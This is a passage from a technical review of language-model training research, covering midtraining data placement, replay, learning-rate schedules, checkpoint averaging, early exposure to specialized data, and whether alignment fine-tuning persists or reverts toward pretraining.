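| Mathematics | 6.37× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Instructions | 2.77× | 2.06× | 4.80× |

Recency cannot explain the difference in the first column, since both methods put the target data last. Kotha and Liang think the single run does better because it doesn't reset the optimizer or raise the learning rate again. They therefore ask developers to release the checkpoint from just before the learning rate decays, along with its optimizer state, so that others can finish the run on their own data.

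Developers usually use replay to prevent forgetting, but in these experiments, replaying general web text in the final phase improved performance on the target data itself. Replay may help by making the switch to the target data less abrupt, since a sudden switch can cause a spike in loss. It may also reduce overfitting, in which the model learns accidental features of a small, repeated sample. Replay had this effect in a simple regression model that Kotha and Liang built.

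In a single run, replay also raises the learning rate used on the target data. If three quarters of the final phase is general text, the phase grows from about 3% of the run to 12.5%, and the average learning rate for the target data rises from about 16% of the peak to 60%. The higher rate may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because replay also helped in separate fine-tuning, where the learning-rate schedule stretches to fit the phase. In fine-tuning, replay improved data efficiency by factors of 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

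For mathematics and instructions, saving all the target data for the end without replay gave the worst loss of all the data orders tested. Moving some of it earlier in the run helped, and once the model had seen most of the target data early, replay made little difference. For code, replay alone achieved the full gain.

These models were too small to do better than chance on ordinary benchmarks, so Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Replay improved accuracy on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by up to 2%. These tests support using replay in fine-tuning, but nobody has yet checked the larger figures for schedules at that scale.

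### Which part of the recipe does the work

Researchers can measure the effect of small steps by lowering the learning rate without changing the data. Walsh and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and compared the result with the same decay on several selected data mixes. Each run used 50 billion tokens. The table shows the average score on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks and the score on 200 GSM8K questions.

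| Data during the decay | Multiple choice | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 28.5 |
| Original pretraining mix | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web with instructions | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web with mathematics | 75.7 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web with both | 75.7 | 46.5 |

Decay on the original mix produced 4.4 of the best mix's 6.1-point gain on multiple choice. The run also added 50 billion tokens of training, but this was only about 1% more than the model had already had. For general knowledge and reasoning, then, most of what looks like a benefit of selected data came from the falling learning rate. For word problems, the decay alone did nothing measurable, and the whole improvement depended on the data. (With only 200 questions, differences of a few points in the last column could be chance.)

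Comparing the mixes shows the effect of content, because the position and schedule stay the same, but it does not show whether the relevant data have to be concentrated. A smaller OLMo 2 experiment tested this by diluting about 200 million tokens of mathematical data with different amounts of web text. The model scored 63.5% on the GSM8K sample when mathematics made up 35% of the data, and 61% when it made up about 12%. The amount of relevant data seems to matter much more than its concentration, at least over this range. Kotha and Liang's results with replay also suggest that some dilution can help.

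The effect of recency is harder to isolate because moving a block of data within a run usually changes the learning rate it is trained at. This complicates the natural test, which is to move the useful block while keeping the data and schedule fixed, as Bergsma and colleagues did with code-rich text. In early experiments with a cosine schedule, Kotha and Liang found that putting target data at the end was worse than spreading it evenly, probably because the last steps were too small. Moving the block within a run at a constant learning rate would be a cleaner test of recency.

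The mathematical gains also owe a lot to the data's similarity to the test. The OLMo 2 developers tested TinyGSM, a collection of synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K, with solutions written as code. Annealing on this version left the model at 25% on the GSM8K sample, slightly below where it started. After another model rewrote the solutions in ordinary language, as in GSM8K, annealing on them raised the score to 65.5%. The rewritten set was about twice as large, but size is unlikely to explain such a difference, because the original version brought no gain.

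Including a benchmark's own training questions does not always raise the score. The filtered web mix in the table contained the GSM8K training set, but the set made up only 0.003% of the tokens, and the score did not change. The mix with instructions contained none of that set and scored 46%. Its broad range of questions and answers evidently helped the model solve such problems or present the answers.

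Benchmarks that did not guide the choice of data are a better measure of general improvement. On two such benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model improved modestly during midtraining, gaining 5.8 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. It gained 43.4 points on GSM8K, but the developers had designed synthetic data specifically for that benchmark and used some of its test questions to choose the mix of mathematical data.

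Recent recipes still include material close to the tests. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a midtraining mix that includes the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Its developers removed documents that shared any 13-token sequence with a test question. This helps prevent the model from memorizing answers, but the model still practises the same kinds of problem. They also gave the comparison models the same midtraining, so the comparison between architectures is fair even if the midtraining raises all the scores. The Soofi S annealing data include paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, and Droste and colleagues disclosed a contamination incident that affected four of these sets. Tests of documents about AI conduct added late in training face a similar problem if the questions closely resemble the documents.

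### How long the final phase should last

The length of the final phase varies widely among developers. The table gives it as a percentage of all base-model training up to the end of that phase. The OLMo 2 figure is for one of its three runs.

| Model | Final phase, tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 40 million | 0.0003% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50 billion | 1.3% |
| ZGCM-1 7B | 600 billion | 13% |
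| Soofi S | 6.6 trillion | 25% |
| *Closing the Loop* | 100 billion | 32% |

Steven Feng and colleagues at Nvidia found in *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) that a final phase on a selected data mix worked best when it covered 40% of training. The 5–10% that suited Kotha and Liang's models refers instead to the share of training over which the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues found that the exact length of this decay made little difference to performance, provided it was close to 10% of the run.

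The best length of a data phase varies partly because of the learning-rate schedule. With a cosine decay to 10% of the peak rate, a phase of selected data that starts 60% of the way through training begins at about 41% of the peak, while one that starts at 90% begins at about 12%. Under WSD, a phase that starts at 90% can begin at the peak rate.

The supply of good data also limits how long the final phase can be. Kotha and Liang could repeat their 4 million target tokens about 32 times in a single run before the loss on held-out text began to rise. Without other text mixed in, that is enough for only 3% of a short run. OLMo 2's developers repeated their mathematical data twice in a 100-billion-token mix and four times in a 300-billion-token one. A large, varied collection can fill a much longer phase with less repetition.

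A narrow mix should usually have a shorter phase than a broad one, because it displaces more of the general text that keeps other abilities strong. The Soofi S mix is still more than 40% English web pages and documents, so spending 25% of training on it is less risky than spending that much on mathematics alone. Some phases are also long because they have a second purpose. *ZGCM-1* (2026) used midtraining to extend the length of text its model could handle from 16,000 tokens to 256,000 in three stages, while adding more reasoning data and records of AI agents at work.

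## Sorting a whole run by quality under a falling learning rate

Midtraining recipes divide the data into a few blocks and put the best one last. Many developers already score every document for quality to filter web text, so they could also use the scores to sort the entire run from worst to best. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the results of ordering pretraining data as mixed, although sorting this way should help if late data count for more. In an earlier study by Wettig and colleagues, sorting from worst to best improved performance by 0.6%, and the reverse order improved it by 0.5%.

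In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose that the model learns little from the best documents in a sorted run because they arrive when the learning rate is lowest.

### Signal and noise in each step

Luo and colleagues split each batch's gradient into a signal s, which is its expected value, and noise ε. With weights θ and learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent is then

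θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜsₜ − ηₜεₜ

Each weight update has a useful part and a random part. The learning rate multiplies both, so lowering it to reduce noise also reduces progress. Suppose each batch moves the weights one unit in a useful direction and about three units in a random one. Over 100 steps, the useful moves add up to 100 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 30. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same 100 batches produce 10 units of progress and about 3 of noise. The reduction in noise is worth the lost progress if the batches are ordinary, but not if they are the best in the dataset.

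The experiments used AdamW, so the formula for its coefficients gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. With a peak learning rate of 0.003, weight decay of 0.1 and about 14,300 steps, the last tenth of the run accounts for about 35% of the final average at a constant learning rate, about 7% under the WSD schedule in these experiments, and about 0.5% under the cosine schedule. The cosine figure fits the early minimum in Bergsma and colleagues' re-evaluation curves.

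### The same data in three orders

Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text that had already passed a quality filter. They scored each document with a small classifier that measures its similarity to sources such as instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. They compared training on the documents in ascending order of score (best last), descending order (best first) and a random shuffle. The WSD and cosine schedules both ended at 0.3% of the peak rate. The table shows average scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The last row averages the final six checkpoints of each constant-rate run.

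| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best last | Best first | Gain from best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 | +1.57 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 | +0.60 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 | – | −0.22 |
| Constant, averaged | 50.10 | 50.94 | – | +0.84 |

Ascending order helped most at a constant learning rate, as the explanation predicts. But it helped more under cosine than under WSD, even though cosine gives the last documents much smaller steps. Validation loss fits the explanation better, since ascending order had a large advantage at a constant rate, little under WSD and even less under cosine.

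The best evidence comes from varying the learning-rate decay while keeping the data order fixed. Luo and colleagues lowered the rate over 0%, 6%, 18% or 37% of the run, and separately varied the final rate from 0.003 down to 0.00001. As the decay lasted longer or ended at a lower rate, the validation-loss advantage of ascending quality order shrank until it was negligible.

The validation set consisted of the 100,000 highest-scoring documents in a held-out part of the data. An ascending run ends on very similar text, so some of its advantage at a constant learning rate may come from that match rather than from a generally better model. Smaller steps at the end would also weaken the effect of this match.

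The learning rate may also explain why some earlier studies preferred "folding", which splits the data into several parts and sorts each separately, so that good documents appear throughout the run. With a 500-million-parameter model and a low peak learning rate of 0.0001, folding scored 39.22 and shuffling scored 38.75. At a peak rate of 0.003, every order scored much higher, and folding scored slightly lower than shuffling, at 44.77 against 45.13.

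### Stopping the decay at a third of the peak

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate less. Luo and colleagues got the best results on shuffled data with an ending rate close to zero. On data sorted by ascending quality, the best ending rate was about 0.001, a third of the peak, and the run with that rate beat the best shuffled run. By the AdamW formula, this change raises the last tenth's share of the final average from about 7% to about 17%.

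A developer who tests sorted data with a schedule tuned for shuffled data will therefore underestimate the benefit of sorting. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) proves a similar point in a simplified model. At a constant learning rate, the best plan uses one kind of data and then switches completely to the other. That plan can stop being the best when the learning rate decays linearly instead, even if nothing else changes.

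Batch size matters as well, because larger batches also reduce noise. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) treats high-quality data as data with less noise, and derives a score for each moment t in a run of length T:

S(t) = K(T − t) / b(t)²

Here b is the batch size, and K describes how strongly noise from that moment still affects the final loss. The best data should go where the score is highest, which is the end of the run if the batch size is constant. If the batch size grows in proportion to √K, the score is the same everywhere, and every placement works equally well.

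### Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the rate

The other remedy is to keep the learning rate at its peak and average the last few checkpoints. Luo and colleagues call the combination of sorted data and averaging Curriculum Model Averaging.

A short calculation shows why averaging can stand in for decay. Let M₀ be the weights one interval before the first of six checkpoints, and let g₁ to g₆ be the total changes over the six intervals that follow. The equal average of the checkpoints is

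M₀ + g₁ + (5/6)g₂ + (4/6)g₃ + (3/6)g₄ + (2/6)g₅ + (1/6)g₆

In the average, the last weight updates count least, as they would under a linear decay. But the model made all of them at the full learning rate, so each gradient reflects the full progress from the batches before it. If the six checkpoints cover only a short stretch of training, the average also loses little of that progress.

A toy model in the paper shows the trade-off. It has M data points, each closer to the ideal weights than the one before, with random noise in another direction. If the starting distance is L and the rate decays over the last T steps, the final loss is roughly proportional to

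L² × [(T/M)² + 1/T]

The first term grows with T because a longer decay gives more influence to older, worse data. The second is the remaining noise. If the decay always covers a tenth of the run, the first term stays at L²/100 however much data there is. If T grows only as M^(2/3), both terms shrink as the run gets longer, and averaging about that many final steps reduces the error at the same rate. The model's assumptions favour sorting, though, because only the last data point has the right value and a shuffled run converges toward the average of all of them.

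In the real experiments, sorting and averaging together scored 50.94, only 0.38 points above an ordinary shuffled WSD run. Averaging without sorting scored 0.46 points below that run. So replacing decay with averaging slightly lowered the score on shuffled data, but worked better when the data was sorted.

### How large the gains are beside noise

The gains were larger in a setting that resembles midtraining, with 29 billion tokens of less carefully filtered web text followed by 5 billion tokens of the better data. Sorting everything and averaging checkpoints raised the average score from 47.49 to 48.69, a gain of 1.20 points over a shuffled WSD run. Sorting alone, with WSD, gained 0.52 points, and averaging alone, with a constant learning rate, gained 0.22. Combining sorting, averaging and a moderate learning rate decay gained the most, 1.64 or 1.68 points (the paper gives both figures).

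Luo and colleagues did not report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the run-to-run noise is unknown. The limited number of test questions adds further error. The ARC-Challenge scores move in steps of 1/299, so that test has only 299 questions, and several others have between 500 and 2,000. By a rough calculation, the difference between two models' average scores has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on how often the models answer the same questions correctly, and this does not include variation between training runs.

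The 0.38-point gain could therefore easily be chance, and the 1.20-point gain is only suggestive. Even the 1.57-point gain at a constant rate is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because 1.13 points of it come from ARC-Challenge alone. The midtraining gain has better support, because it includes a 1.6-point rise on MMLU, by far the largest test, and a separate run that sorted each phase on its own reached the same average. Sorting and averaging also gained 1.06 points when all the data came from the less filtered collection.

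Other results are harder to explain. With averaging, sorting only the final, high-quality phase brought no gain, even though small steps are supposed to waste those documents. Sorting the earlier phase as well produced the whole improvement. Luo and colleagues suggest that this order lets the model forget harmful text from early in the run, but they did not test this. When they sorted by a second quality score, PreSelect, the best run scored 49.51, about a point below the shuffled WSD run in the main experiment, which appears to have used the same data.

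In very small models, noise can easily hide an effect of data order or be mistaken for one. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) compared five orders, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. In its four-layer models, easy-to-hard had the lowest loss of the five when the learning rate decayed and the highest when it stayed constant, but all the differences were within the range of three runs with different seeds.

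### A test on 1.4 trillion tokens

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a 2-billion-parameter model in *Puro-2B*. After initial training on 439 billion tokens, the model was trained on another 960 billion, divided into 376 buckets. Each source's share was about the same in every bucket, but where a source had quality scores, later buckets held its higher-scoring documents. This design separates sorting by quality from the change of subject matter in most midtraining recipes.

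The developers fitted a curve of performance against training compute for shuffled data, then used it to calculate how much compute a shuffled run would need to match each sorted run. It would need 1.65 times as much as the sorted run with ordinary decay, and 2.40 times as much as the one with checkpoint averaging. Both ratios depend on extending the curve beyond the budgets used to fit it. After seeing the results, the developers chose the best of three ways to finish the run, which may inflate the second ratio.

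Sorting helped here even with ordinary decay, possibly because the learning rate fell gradually over all 960 billion tokens, so much of the better data still arrived at a moderate rate. The final recipe also departed from ordinary decay much less than a constant rate would. It followed the decay until about the last 2% of the run, then held the rate at the low level it had reached and averaged six checkpoints. The advantage over the shuffled model persisted after both models had the same fine-tuning, including in repeated runs on grade-school mathematics.

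These results favour some decay over none, as do the gains from short decays in Kotha and Liang's experiments and in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. The problem arises when the learning rate is already very low by the time the good data arrive.

### Reweighting the loss instead of reordering the data

A developer can also give data more influence without changing when the model sees it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, mixed web text and mathematics throughout training and multiplied the loss on the mathematics by a chosen factor. In plain gradient descent, doubling the loss on one kind of data has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that data.

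The models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 26.25 billion tokens of web text and 3.75 billion of mathematics, with one cosine learning-rate schedule across the whole run. The table shows final GSM8K scores for three optimizers, including ActGD, which the paper introduces.

| Optimizer | Mathematics first | Mathematics last | Mixed | Mixed, mathematics loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
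| AdamW | 0.8 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 31.2 |
| Muon | 0.8 | 36.6 | 27.7 | 38.6 |
| ActGD | 0.6 | 11.5 | 28.6 | 34.2 |

Models that trained on the mathematics first lost between 8 and 26 points from their earlier best and ended below 1%. Some of that drop may have come from forgetting the answer format rather than losing skill. Putting the mathematics last lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.1 to 1.7 points. In both orders, the models forgot some of what they had learned from the data that stopped appearing.

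With AdamW and ActGD, saving the mathematics for the end was worse than mixing it in, as expected when a cosine schedule leaves only small steps. With Muon it was better, so the harm from small late steps seems to depend on the optimizer. Mixing with a doubled loss beat every other arrangement on GSM8K and also improved MMLU over ordinary mixing. Each result comes from a single run, but gains of 6 to 11 points on 1,319 questions are much less likely to be due to chance than gains of one point.

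Li and colleagues also tested a rule that sets each domain's factor automatically, in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss. In a 240-billion-token run that included code, the rule raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8% and improved the other four benchmarks. But when mathematics already made up half the data, it lowered MMLU by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

Reweighting probably cannot offset the low learning rate if the end of the run contains only good data. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss on every document by the same factor soon has almost no effect. Reweighting needs batches that mix different kinds of data.

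### Adjusting the mix as new data arrive

Developers cannot always mix all their data from the start, because some of it becomes available only later. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 150 to 530 million parameters on five domains that arrived one at a time. Without replay, the models severely forgot earlier domains.

The OP-MIX method chooses how much old data to replay at each stage. It briefly trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, one mostly on old data and one mostly on new. It then blends the adapters in different proportions to predict the effect of different data mixes without a full training run for each. For the smallest model, OP-MIX chose roughly 40% old data on average when the second domain arrived.

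At that stage, loss on the old domain rose by 1.0% with 10% replay, fell by 1.4% with 30%, and fell by 2.5% with OP-MIX. Training on a new domain therefore need not cause forgetting if the mix includes enough old data. But loss on the new domain was higher with OP-MIX (2.564) than with 10% replay (2.532). Replay had the opposite effect on the new domain for Kotha and Liang, probably because they trained their models on a small stock of new data many times. Hu and colleagues had plenty of new text and a fixed number of steps, so every replayed document replaced a new one.

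## How early exposure protects learning from later training

Most of the placement experiments so far measured a model at the end of a training stage. But developers post-train their base models, and customers often fine-tune the result on their own data, so it also matters which effects survive the next stage.

Feng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore compared each model's immediate loss with its retained loss. If a developer teaches a model music and a customer then fine-tunes it on chemistry, the immediate loss is the model's loss on held-out music before the chemistry training, and the retained loss is its loss on held-out music afterward. Retained loss measures the final loss rather than how much the loss rose, so a model can't do well on it just because it had little to forget.

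### Equal before fine-tuning, unequal after it

Each model went through three stages. The first was pretraining on C4, a public collection of web text, with about 10 billion tokens for a 135-million-parameter model and 20 billion for a 1-billion-parameter one. The second stage taught the model either music or instruction following. Feng and colleagues call this stage post-training even when the subject is music. The third stage simulated the customer's training and used chemistry, instructions or music, depending on the experiment.

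In the first experiment, the 135-million-parameter models differed only in how much of the music data they had already seen during pretraining: none of it, a quarter, half, three quarters, or all of it once. Feng and colleagues repeated this with music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Even the largest would make up only about 3% of pretraining. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, which reports similar experiments, also describes the early data as a few percent of the mix. Every model then trained on music alone, repeating the data as needed until its loss on held-out music stopped improving.

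Early exposure made almost no difference to the immediate loss, so a developer comparing these models before release would have had no reason to prefer one over another. After the same chemistry training, however, models that had seen more music in pretraining had lower retained loss, for all three collection sizes. The results are published as curves without exact values, with losses from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

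### Dividing one pass through the data

The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, so the amount of music, rather than its timing, could explain the result. In a second experiment, each model therefore trained on every piece exactly once. If a quarter of the collection went into pretraining, only the other three quarters remained for the second stage.

With the total amount of music fixed, moving more of it into pretraining raised the immediate loss but lowered the retained loss. The immediate loss was lowest when all of the music was saved for the second stage, so the model with the best immediate result was not the one that retained the most.

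Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. Their description of the curves does not quite support this, because they also report that retained loss fell consistently as the early share grew, which would favour moving everything into pretraining. It is safer to conclude that saving everything for the end was not the best choice for retention. A developer who cares about both losses would still choose a mixture, since one gets worse as the other improves.

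### Other settings and larger models

A comparison at one learning rate could mislead, because a customer who fine-tunes at a lower rate gets a model that forgets less but also learns less chemistry. Feng and colleagues therefore varied the settings of the second and third stages and kept only the models that no other model beat on both losses. These models form a frontier of the lowest retained loss available at each level of performance on the new task. The table shows whether early exposure improved this frontier.

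| Parameters | Taught in the second stage | Better frontier with early exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | Music | Yes |
| 135 million | Instructions (FLAN) | Yes |
| 1 billion | Music | Yes |
| 1 billion | Instructions (FLAN) | Not noticeably |
| 1 billion | Assistant data (Tulu 3) | Yes |

FLAN is an older collection of tasks phrased as instructions, while Tulu 3 is a modern mix of chat, mathematics, code, safety and multilingual examples. In the one case where the frontier did not improve, early exposure still helped the model keep its performance on general web text.

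The developer can also change the second stage. Replaying 1% general web text improved the frontier of the small models, and so did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Both added to the benefit of early exposure. At 1 billion parameters, replay alone barely improved the frontier, which fits Kotha and Liang's finding that replay matters little once a model has seen some of the target data during pretraining. Dropout still helped the model retain music, but often made it worse on general text.

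To look for the same pattern in a larger model, Feng and colleagues took a public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been fine-tuned on Tulu 3 and trained it on 52 million tokens of chemistry. They then measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of the Tulu examples. The loss rose least on examples that the base model had already predicted well before fine-tuning. Among examples that the fine-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

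This is a correlation, since nobody chose which examples would be familiar. An example that resembles ordinary web text may be both easier for the base model and reinforced more by later training. But the comparison rules out the possibility that the model forgot the unfamiliar examples more only because it was worse at them to begin with.

### Why early exposure might protect a skill

The proposed explanation is that early exposure lets a network develop separate features for a skill. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network has learned to use. Without early exposure, the network has to learn the skill by altering features it also uses for other things, and later training reverses those changes.

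A toy network shows how this could happen. Suppose its output is s + p × q, where s responds to all text and p × q responds only to music. General text and chemistry both need an output of 1, and music needs 3. Pretraining on general text alone sets s to 1 and leaves p and q close to zero. When training switches to music, p and q barely change because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. The network fits the music by raising s to 3. Chemistry training then lowers s to 1 again, and the music output is wrong by 2.

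If pretraining includes some music, the network has time to find the other solution, where s is 1 and p × q is 2. This solution also gives the right output for music, so the two networks look the same before the chemistry training. They differ afterwards because, in this network, s already gives the right output for chemistry, which never uses p × q.

Feng and colleagues analyse a more general network of this kind, with two layers of weights and no other operations between them. Such networks learn the strongest features in their data first. If a feature has strength β in the music data, and music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's strength in the mix is αβ. The network can therefore learn a strong feature even when music is rare. For example, 2% music would be enough if β were 5 and the threshold for learning a feature were 0.1.

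Their formal proof does not establish this intuition, because it relies on two conditions that cannot both hold. The first is that the separate features are stronger in the mixed data than the shared features on which music and general text disagree. The second is that the separate features have less than half the strength of that disagreement. The theorem as written therefore covers no actual case. In *Learning to Remember*, a thesis on the same experiments, Feng (2026) recommends reading the theory as an illustration of a mechanism, not as a proof about modern language models.

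The evidence for the mechanism in real models is indirect. Models with early exposure lost less performance on general text while learning the new skill, as one would expect if learning it required less change to shared features. Looking for separate music features inside the trained networks would be a more direct test.

### Repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) studied whether an organization with a small specialized dataset should save it for fine-tuning, as most do, or also mix it into pretraining. They measured performance right after fine-tuning on that dataset, so their main results concern immediate loss.

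Baek and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, drawing up to 5% of the tokens from a collection of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each collection had about 300 million tokens, so at 5% the model went through it about 33 times. They then trained all the models on the collection alone, with no limit on repetition, and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text.

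The table compares models that had early exposure with models pretrained only on general text. The second column shows the reduction in loss after fine-tuning. The third shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens the early-exposure models needed to match the others. The last shows how much of the gap between ordinary 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models the early-exposure models closed.

| Collection | Reduction in loss | Saving in tokens | Gap to the larger model closed |
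|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

For proofs, the smaller model with early exposure beat the larger one without it. On multiple-choice questions, mixing in 2% of the specialized data raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. The models with early exposure also lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed to change less.

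These gains seem to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found almost no effect on immediate loss. The results probably differ because Feng's models saw the early data at most once during pretraining. A small gain would also be hard to see in their plots, since a 2% reduction in a loss of 1.5 is only 0.03 and the curves cover a range of 0.8.

Early exposure helped more when the specialized data were less familiar. Baek and colleagues tested this with English-to-Japanese translation by varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining. Adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining reduced the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

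### Repetition and timing

Much of the gain in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* comes from repetition, but the number of passes alone doesn't explain it. Models without early exposure could also be fine-tuned on the data for any number of passes, but after about five, their loss on held-out text began to rise. During pretraining, a model could go through the same collection dozens of times and keep improving, because nearly everything else in each batch was general text. The model that had already seen the music 33 times even overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing it for the first time.

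Repetition in pretraining has limits too. Baek and colleagues model the loss on held-out specialized text after T tokens of pretraining as

loss = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^g

The first two terms are the loss on the specialized training data, which falls as training continues. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on held-out text, and it widens as the model overfits. The constants depend on the share of specialized data, and a larger share makes the gap widen faster.

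The formula, fitted to runs with up to 5% music, correctly predicted that the loss in a run with 10% would start to rise at about 70 billion tokens, when the model had been through the collection roughly 23 times. The best share of music therefore falls as pretraining gets longer. A 10% share worked best in runs of less than 30 billion tokens, while 2% overtook 5% at around 280 billion.

When Baek and colleagues cut the music collection to 30 million or 3 million tokens, mixing it in from the start helped in a run of 40 billion tokens, but in longer runs it helped less and could do harm. For the 30-million-token collection, it worked better to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and include 1% music only in the last 20 billion.

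That last result comes closest in the study to testing timing alone. Training on 0.1% music throughout the 200 billion tokens gives the same 6.7 passes through the collection as training on 1% music for only the last 20 billion. The learning rate was also nearly constant, because the schedule was designed for a run ten times as long. Later exposure gave the lower loss after fine-tuning. However, the music was ten times more concentrated in the late version, so timing was not the only difference.

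Baek and colleagues interpret their replay tests as evidence that timing matters, but the tests cannot show whether early exposure worked because it came early or because the music was so diluted. Adding 10% or 20% general text to fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not close the gap with models that had early exposure. However, even the mix with 20% general text was 80% music, whereas pretraining was at least 95% general text. The results support mixing a fairly large specialized collection into pretraining at a low rate, but they do not fully support the study's advice to include specialized data as early as possible.

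When Feng's models trained on all their music exactly once, moving some of it earlier raised the immediate loss but lowered the retained loss, so repetition cannot explain this result. The move also necessarily made the music less concentrated, so learning the skill alongside general text, rather than learning it early, may have protected it.

### Reversion towards the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They divide it into resistance, the difficulty of moving a pretrained model away from its original behaviour, and rebound, the model's tendency to return faster the further it has moved.

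Ji and colleagues attribute this to the relative volume of data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among its datasets, and it fits the largest one best. They compare this to a region that directs its resources to a large city before its villages.

In their theorem, a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

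size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment training used a billion, new data would affect the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, in which the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the data pooled together, so its result doesn't depend on the order of training. A thousand documents about honesty would have the same weight at the start of pretraining as in the last stage. The argument therefore supports using more alignment data, but not using it earlier. It also cannot explain Feng's experiment with a fixed amount of music, where dividing the music differently between stages changed the result even though the pooled data stayed the same.

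Taken literally, Ji and colleagues' theorem also doesn't support the claim that the model is getting worse. They prove that a certain quantity rises for both older datasets as the new data grow, and they interpret the rise as worse performance. But they define the quantity as a constant minus the ratio of the text's compressed length to its original length, so it rises when compression improves. The theorem still supports the ratio between the two datasets' changes.

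The experiments do not depend on the theorem. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had the checkpoints answer new prompts, then trained checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

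Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has more than one explanation. The earlier checkpoint's answers may have been easier to predict. The backward training also targeted a model that had already had some fine-tuning, so the experiment shows a partial reversal of fine-tuning, not a return to the pretraining data.

To test for rebound, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models with more positive training started out better, but they fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their original behaviour. For film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative examples came first, so it does not depend on bad behaviour being easier to learn.

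Rebound was stronger in larger models and in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The checkpoint result fits the volume argument, but later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than how much data they were trained on. The result could equally reflect catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes fine-tuned skills more fragile for reasons unrelated to relative volume.

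The opposing examples make these tests hard to apply to ordinary fine-tuning. A model that becomes unsafe after training on unsafe answers may be learning from those answers rather than returning to behaviour learned in pretraining. A sharper test would vary the pretraining data and check whether the model moved towards it during neutral training. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, they did not test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

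If models do revert, pretraining content matters a great deal because it determines what they revert to. Examples of good conduct in the pretraining data could make reversion less harmful. But if the volume argument is right, a few billion tokens of such examples would have little effect among trillions of other tokens.

### From music and chemistry to values

The toy network does not show that values learned early would survive later training. Its music feature survived because chemistry never used it, whereas later training of an assistant does use whatever governs its conduct. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a model to comply with every request trains directly against its refusals. Feng leaves open what happens when the earlier and later data conflict, or even when they are closely related.

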